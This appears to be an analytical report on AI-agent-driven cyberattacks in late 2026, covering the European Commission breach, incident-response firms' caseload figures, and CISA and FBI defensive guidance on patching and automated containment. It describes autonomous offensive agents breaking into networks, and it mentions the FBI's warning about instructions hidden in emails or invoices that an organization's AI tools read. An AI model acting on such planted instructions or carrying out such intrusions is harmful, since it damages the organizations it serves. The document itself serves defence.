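On 22 October, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, noticed the first signs of an attack. It confirmed the attack on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" involving a publicly available tool, but didn't name the tool or suggest a motive, according to Martin. Asked about the delay, Regnier said publicizing defensive measures could make them less effective.

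*European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that an unnamed EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified the link with ARTEX. This claim is more specific than those of the US officials, who were also unnamed. They said only that hackers had "likely" used the tool, whereas the EU official attributed the finding to the body responsible for investigating such attacks.

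The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission itself took several services offline as a precaution, so the length of the disruption is a poor measure of what the attackers did.

The Commission first said it had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly. Five days later, it had found that the attack exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, its online training site, and it had suspended access to the site (Kovacs, 2026, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*). The second statement doesn't strictly contradict the first, but it is a reason to treat early assurances about lost data, including those about the US breaches, as provisional.

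"AI-generated" suggests a high degree of autonomy, but the Commission hasn't said what the agents did or whether they used new techniques. It had disclosed two other breaches in 2026, in January and March. Both happened before ARTEX existed, so attackers evidently didn't need it to get into the Commission's systems.

Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne told Martin that widely available AI tools let attackers find and exploit flaws faster, more cheaply and "with less skill than ever before", and that the use of ARTEX wasn't the main lesson. Williams agrees with CISA about speed and with the FBI about skill.

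### How much incident work has grown

Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, and most reported large increases in breaches. Many put the rise at 30% to 100% (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, Claims Journal, 2026, reprinted from Reuters).

The figures are for October. The reprint is dated 1 December, so its reference to "last month" could be misread as November, but BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) shows that the story first appeared on 30 November. Some firms compared October with the same month in 2025, and others with the rest of 2026. Greig mentions only the comparison with the previous year, and Kobie writes that breaches have "doubled", which is the top of the range.

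The firms also counted different things:

| Firm | What it counted | Change | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Fivefold | — |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Tripled | October 2025 |
| Wiz (owned by Google) | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Threefold | — |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than doubled | 2026 average |
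| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up by about two-thirds | October 2025 or similar |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | Flat | October 2025 |

Seven firms gave figures that clearly compare October 2026 with October 2025. The median is 41%, from Rapid7. This is a rough guide at best, because it gives a small consultancy the same weight as a company with thousands of customers.

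The largest increases are mostly in requests for help, which probably exaggerate the growth in attacks. A company that has just found an intruder may call three response firms before one has a free team, so a single breach is recorded as three requests. This overcounting grows as more firms reach capacity, and several had. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said the company turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Segal gave no number, and if Sygnia rarely turned anyone away in the first half of the year, a few calls would have been enough to match that total.

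### How much of the rise is due to AI

The survey doesn't show that AI caused the increase. Reuters doesn't report how many of any firm's incidents involved an AI tool, and even that number wouldn't establish the cause. Suppose a firm handled 100 incidents in October 2025 and 160 a year later, and found signs of an AOF in 50 of the 160. AOFs could have caused fewer than 50 of the 60 extra incidents, because some of those attackers would have broken in with older tools if AOFs hadn't existed. They could also have caused more than 50, because some of the other 110 incidents may have involved an AOF that left no signs.

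Some of the growth also started too early for ARTEX to have caused it. ARTEX appeared only in July, and Rapid7 described its 41% increase as part of "a year-long climb in volume". Other AOFs were available before then, but there is little evidence that attackers used them widely.

AI can also create work for responders without attacking anyone. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that responders were dealing with new vulnerabilities and false alarms as well as attacks. After weeks of news about what the industry calls "Black October", nervous companies are also more likely to call responders about things they would have ignored in the spring.

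Defenders may also be detecting a larger share of attacks. If AOFs are as noisy as the NCSC says, attacks that use them are easier to notice, so recorded incidents will rise faster than attacks do.

Security firms have a commercial interest in alarm about attacks because they sell protection and emergency help. A shortage of responders lets them charge more and encourages customers to book a team in advance. Sophos, Huntress and Rapid7 would also benefit from alarm, so their less dramatic figures deserve extra weight. However, Sophos said that its billable hours rose 23% while the number of incidents stayed flat, so each case took more work on average.

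Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. He said lower-level intrusions were spiking but the number of severe incidents had stayed level. This roughly fits CISA's account if AOFs let attackers try many more targets without making them much better at getting deep into a network. Better detection would produce the same pattern, because the attacks that defenders used to miss were probably minor.

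AOFs probably explain some of the October increase, but nobody has published the data needed to say whether they account for a tenth of it or most of it. The timing fits. The NCSC dates its rise to September, and *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend* (Marchive, 2026) describes a wave of such attacks that appeared in Asia that month and then spread. The NCSC's observation is better evidence than the survey on this point, because it concerns AI-assisted attacks in particular and the agency doesn't sell incident response.

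Segal describes an American company that decided to pay a ransomware gang. When it tried to, the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." Segal took this as a sign that even the attackers were struggling to keep up. The gang may not have used AI, but it could break into companies faster than it could collect ransoms, which suggests that the automation does not extend to collecting payment.

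## What CISA and the FBI tell defenders to do

CISA groups its advice into reducing exposure, detecting intrusions and preparing to respond. Reducing exposure should keep attackers out or limit how far they get, and the other two are for intrusions it fails to prevent or contain.

### CISA's three groups of measures

An organization can reduce its exposure by taking systems off the internet. Attackers then find less during reconnaissance and have fewer ways to gain initial access. If a system has to stay online, CISA recommends adding other protections to offset the risk. Installing security updates promptly also prevents initial access through flaws that have a fix.

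Multifactor authentication (MFA) helps protect accounts from stolen passwords by requiring something besides the password, often a code sent to the user's phone. But an attacker can trick someone into typing the code into a fake login page, then use it on the real one. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a physical security key that works only with the genuine site, prevents this. CISA also wants organizations to drop older login methods, which often accept a password alone.

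MFA does little for accounts that belong to programs, because a program can't physically use a security key. The credentials stolen in the ConnectWise attack belonged to an application, so MFA for customers' employees would not have stopped the sign-ins. For these accounts, CISA relies on least privilege, which means giving every account and program only the permissions it needs. This makes privileged access harder to get and a stolen account less useful.

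Network segmentation interrupts lateral movement by dividing a network into parts and restricting traffic between them. An intruder who takes over a supplier portal then can't go straight to the payroll server.

CISA tells organizations to copy their logs to a separate, protected system. An intruder with administrator rights can delete the records on a machine they control, but the copies should survive. Defenders need these logs to notice the stages of an attack, though logging doesn't stop any stage by itself. Bursts of activity can reveal reconnaissance or lateral movement, and unusual outgoing traffic can reveal exfiltration.

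Organizations should rehearse their response plans and name people authorized to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". Containment means cutting the intruder off, for example by disconnecting a machine or disabling an account, and it can interrupt an intrusion at any stage after the break-in. Staff should also practice saving disk images and memory contents for investigators.

### Directive 26-04

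For advice on which updates to install first, CISA refers readers to Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which it issued on 10 June 2026, a few weeks before ARTEX appeared. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the deadline for fixing a flaw depends on four questions:

- Can people outside the organization reach the affected system?
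- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
- Would the attacker get total control of the system, rather than partial control?

InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*, a post from a company that helps agencies comply, lists the deadlines for all 16 combinations of answers. They reduce to four:

| Deadline | Flaws covered |
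| --- | --- |
| 3 days | "Yes" to at least three questions |
| 14 days | In the catalog, with at most one other "yes"; or not in the catalog, but on an exposed system and either automatable or giving total control |
| 60 days | Not in the catalog, and either on an exposed system with no other "yes" or automatable on an unexposed one |
| Next major upgrade | All others |

If a three-day flaw is in the catalog and gives total control, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

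CISA's patching deadlines are set in calendar days, including weekends and holidays, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). The three days CISA allowed for fixing MONAI Label, the program in which Cairn's agents found a flaw, ended on Thanksgiving. On Tuesday, 27 October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that agencies had until Thursday to fix flaws hackers were already exploiting.

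According to IANS Research, the directive also gave agencies 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days, until 7 December, to start continuously identifying every system reachable from outside. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's summary, applies the December date to the three-day deadline as well. Either way, CISA was already setting deadlines of about three days in October and November.

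IANS Research adds that many agencies had been blocking the network addresses CISA uses to scan their systems, and the directive requires them to stop. CISA may therefore have seen less of federal networks than its monitoring program suggests.

### Who has to comply

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) binds only federal civilian executive branch (FCEB) agencies. It excludes national security systems and certain systems run by the military and the intelligence agencies, so it probably didn't cover the system in the CIA breach. It also covers systems that companies run on an agency's behalf. The agency is responsible for those systems, and a contractor has to comply only if its contract requires it.

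Even agencies, which the new directive binds, may face little punishment if they don't comply. An earlier directive on exploited flaws required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalize those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The two law firms' summaries of the new directive don't mention penalties either.

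The directive and the December alert are only advice for states, cities and companies. But CISA "strongly encouraged" others to adopt the directive's practices, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

The advice could still become mandatory for some defenders. InfusionPoints reports that FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt new rules by 7 December on finding and fixing flaws. IANS Research expects insurers to borrow parts of the directive for their policies. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Zurier that organizations may have to answer for what they did after a government warning.

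### What the FBI adds

In its notice of 5 December, the FBI also recommends putting fewer systems on the internet, but it differs from CISA on what to fix first. It says AI-enabled attacks chain together many small configuration mistakes, so organizations should first remove weaknesses "directly on paths to critical systems". BOD 26-04 rates each flaw by its own features, regardless of what an attacker could reach from the affected machine. A minor weakness on a portal that stores the database password could therefore matter more than its deadline suggests.

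The FBI also recommends replacing the permanent credentials for programs' accounts with short-lived ones that work only for a specific task. An attacker who steals a credential that expires in an hour has to use it within that hour or steal another, though an AI agent can do a lot in that time.

The FBI makes two other recommendations that aren't in CISA's alert. It wants organizations to test their own networks with automated tools, because occasional tests by people only measure how well defenses hold up against people. ARTEX's developer described that tool's purpose in much the same way. The FBI also warns that attackers can hide instructions in emails or invoices that an organization's own AI tools read, and says those tools shouldn't be able to make payments or change records without a person's approval.

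The FBI's Countershift campaign, which runs from 30 November to 1 March, offers help with similar measures. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) lists six areas: responding at machine speed, securing programs' credentials, checking software updates for malicious code, protecting AI systems, verifying people's identities, and keeping services running during an attack. All 55 FBI field offices are taking part, with expertise from CISA and the National Security Agency. Companies, police departments and county governments can join voluntarily.

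The identity checks address attackers who pose as job applicants, employees or suppliers to get real accounts, a problem that CISA's alert doesn't mention. A security key doesn't stop these attackers if the organization issues one to them.

### Should containment be automatic?

CISA and the FBI differ most on containment. CISA wants authorized staff ready to carry out actions that managers have already approved. The FBI writes that core actions, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, should be "configured to execute automatically", and that staff can review the activity afterwards.

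The main argument for automation is speed. The FBI has said that some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that a rural hospital or water utility may have only a handful of IT staff and no one watching alerts overnight. Software can also isolate forty machines at once, which a single analyst can't.

The argument for human control is that alarms are often wrong. A burst of traffic might come from an attacker or from a large backup. If software responds to the backup by disconnecting a hospital's patient records, it causes some of the same harm as a cyberattack. Attackers could also set off alarms on purpose to make an organization shut down its own services.

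Containment can disrupt service even when the alarm is correct. After ConnectWise cut off its attackers, Cloud Backup was not fully restored for 11 days. Harry Thomas of Frenos pointed out to Zurier that whoever gets an alert at a small water utility at 2 a.m. may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Software that responds automatically would need that information in advance.

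A hasty response can also hinder the investigation. Inside Privacy reports that CISA's guidance on BOD 26-04 tells agencies to coordinate containment with evidence collection, so that they don't destroy evidence or alert the attacker. The guidance suggests starting containment 6 to 24 hours after CISA adds a flaw to its catalog. That period starts at the listing, when there may be no sign of an intruder. It isn't a timetable for responding to an alarm and would be far too slow for a three-hour intrusion.

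The choice between automatic containment and waiting for a person depends on how much damage a false alarm does compared with a delay. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the extra damage from waiting, and *F* the damage from an unnecessary shutdown. On average, automatic containment is worthwhile if *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, if *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *D*).

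If disconnecting an employee's laptop unnecessarily costs $100 and waiting during a real attack costs $50,000, automation pays off when more than about one alarm in 500 is real. If the figures for a computer that controls a water plant are $500,000 and $1 million, more than one alarm in three must be real, which is a high rate for an alarm triggered by unusually heavy traffic. These amounts are invented, but the gap between the laptop and the water plant is realistic.

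Countershift allows for this difference. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said organizations should decide which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*). The FBI's position is therefore closer to CISA's than its December notice suggests. The notice's containment passage makes no exception for essential services, but elsewhere the FBI tells organizations to vet suspicious network addresses before blocking them.

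CISA's advice doesn't rule out automation either, since a preapproved action could be a program that an analyst starts with one click. Countershift divides the work between software and people, which seems better than applying either rule to every system. Software can disconnect a laptop or disable a stolen password, but a person should decide what to do about the water plant.

### A worked example

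In this example, an attacker's agents need 180 minutes to get from their first scan of a company to administrator rights. All the timings are invented. The agents break in through a supplier portal, and the company's monitoring software detects them ten minutes later, when the portal starts scanning other machines. The second column shows what the agents would do if nobody stopped them.

| Minute | Intrusion | Staff-run containment | Automatic containment |
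| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Agents start scanning | No alarm | No alarm |
| 50 | They break into the portal | No alarm | No alarm |
| 60 | They scan the internal network | Software alerts the on-call analyst | Software alerts the analyst and disconnects the portal at minute 61 |
| 75 | They search the portal for passwords | Analyst starts checking the alarm | Analyst starts reviewing the disconnection |
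| 100 | They use a password from the portal on a file server | Analyst is still checking | Agents can't reach the portal |
| 110 | They explore the file server | Analyst disconnects the portal | Analyst confirms the attack and keeps the portal offline |
| 130 | They look for a way to get administrator rights | Analyst disables the password and isolates the file server | Agents are still locked out |
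| 180 | They get administrator rights | Analyst stopped them 50 minutes ago | Software stopped them 119 minutes ago |

Both approaches work here, but automatic containment leaves less to clean up because the agents never reach the file server. The staff-run response works only because the analyst doesn't need permission. If a manager took an hour to approve even one stage, such as disconnecting the portal, the final step would move from minute 130 to minute 190, ten minutes after the agents got administrator rights. Preapproval also helps only if someone is on duty to use it.

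Now suppose the alarm is false, because a supplier has uploaded an unusually large batch of invoices and the portal is passing them to other systems. With staff-run containment, the portal stays online while the analyst checks the alarm, but automatic containment takes it offline from minute 61 until the analyst finishes at minute 110. Those 49 minutes offline would do little harm for a supplier portal but serious harm for an emergency dispatch system.

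The time between the alarm and privileged access matters more than the full 180 minutes. If the alarm had come at minute 170, even a well-prepared analyst would have been too late. Automatic containment could still have disconnected the portal at minute 171, but the agents would already have been on the file server with a working password. The software would also have had to recognize and cut off that part of the intrusion.

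### Are the old defenses enough?

Jason Bilnoski, a senior FBI cyber official, told a conference in March 2026 that traditional defenses were still the best response to AI-enabled attacks. "Don't worry about the speed and capability," he said, according to CyberScoop. In September, he told CyberScoop that AI was "taking actors to the next level". Both statements can be true if the same defenses work but organizations have less time to put them in place.

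Evidence from actual attacks mostly supports that view. Security software on individual machines blocked some of the ARTEX activity that the FBI described in November, and many victims in other campaigns had weak passwords or old flaws. Better login protection would have stopped the FortiGate attacker, who didn't exploit any flaws in the firewalls. An agency could meet every deadline in BOD 26-04 and still let in an agent that uses a leaked password, because the directive covers software flaws.

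Organizations have known about these weaknesses for years and still haven't fixed them. Security Arsenal (2026) cites industry data showing that organizations fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities. Tenable, citing Verizon's annual breach report, gives the previous year's figure as 38%. The drop could mean that organizations fixed fewer flaws or had more to fix, but either way they weren't keeping up before ARTEX appeared.

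Federal agencies have also lost money and staff under the Trump administration. AFCEA reports that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, was still confident they could meet the three-day deadline, and said CISA had chosen three days rather than 24 hours because agencies could meet it. CISA found that only 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities needed such a quick fix, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update. If so, the directive could save work by letting staff postpone most fixes.

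Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Even if only 1% of vulnerabilities are urgent, an agency with 50,000 open vulnerabilities would have 500 to fix urgently. CISA's estimate of the urgent share dates from June, and that share may grow as attackers automate more exploits and CISA adds more flaws to its catalog. Butera said CISA could help agencies check for break-ins, but CISA has lost a third of its workforce.

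The objection is strongest for small local governments and utilities, which get advice but no guarantee of help. Thomas and Eichenbaum both want the federal government to fund shared round-the-clock monitoring and regional response teams. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security wants funding for automated defenses because he argues that organizations can't solve the problem just by hiring. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security warns against adding AI tools to "a broken foundation" and recommends basic access controls instead. Security executives have a commercial interest in this spending, and Guccione's company sells access controls, but the shortage they describe is real.

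Some of CISA's measures take far less work than others. A small water utility can take an unused login page off the internet in an afternoon, while dividing up an old network may take months and require people who know how the plant works. Automatic containment could help a utility that has no night staff, but somebody still has to decide what the software may disconnect and test that the water keeps running after a disconnection.
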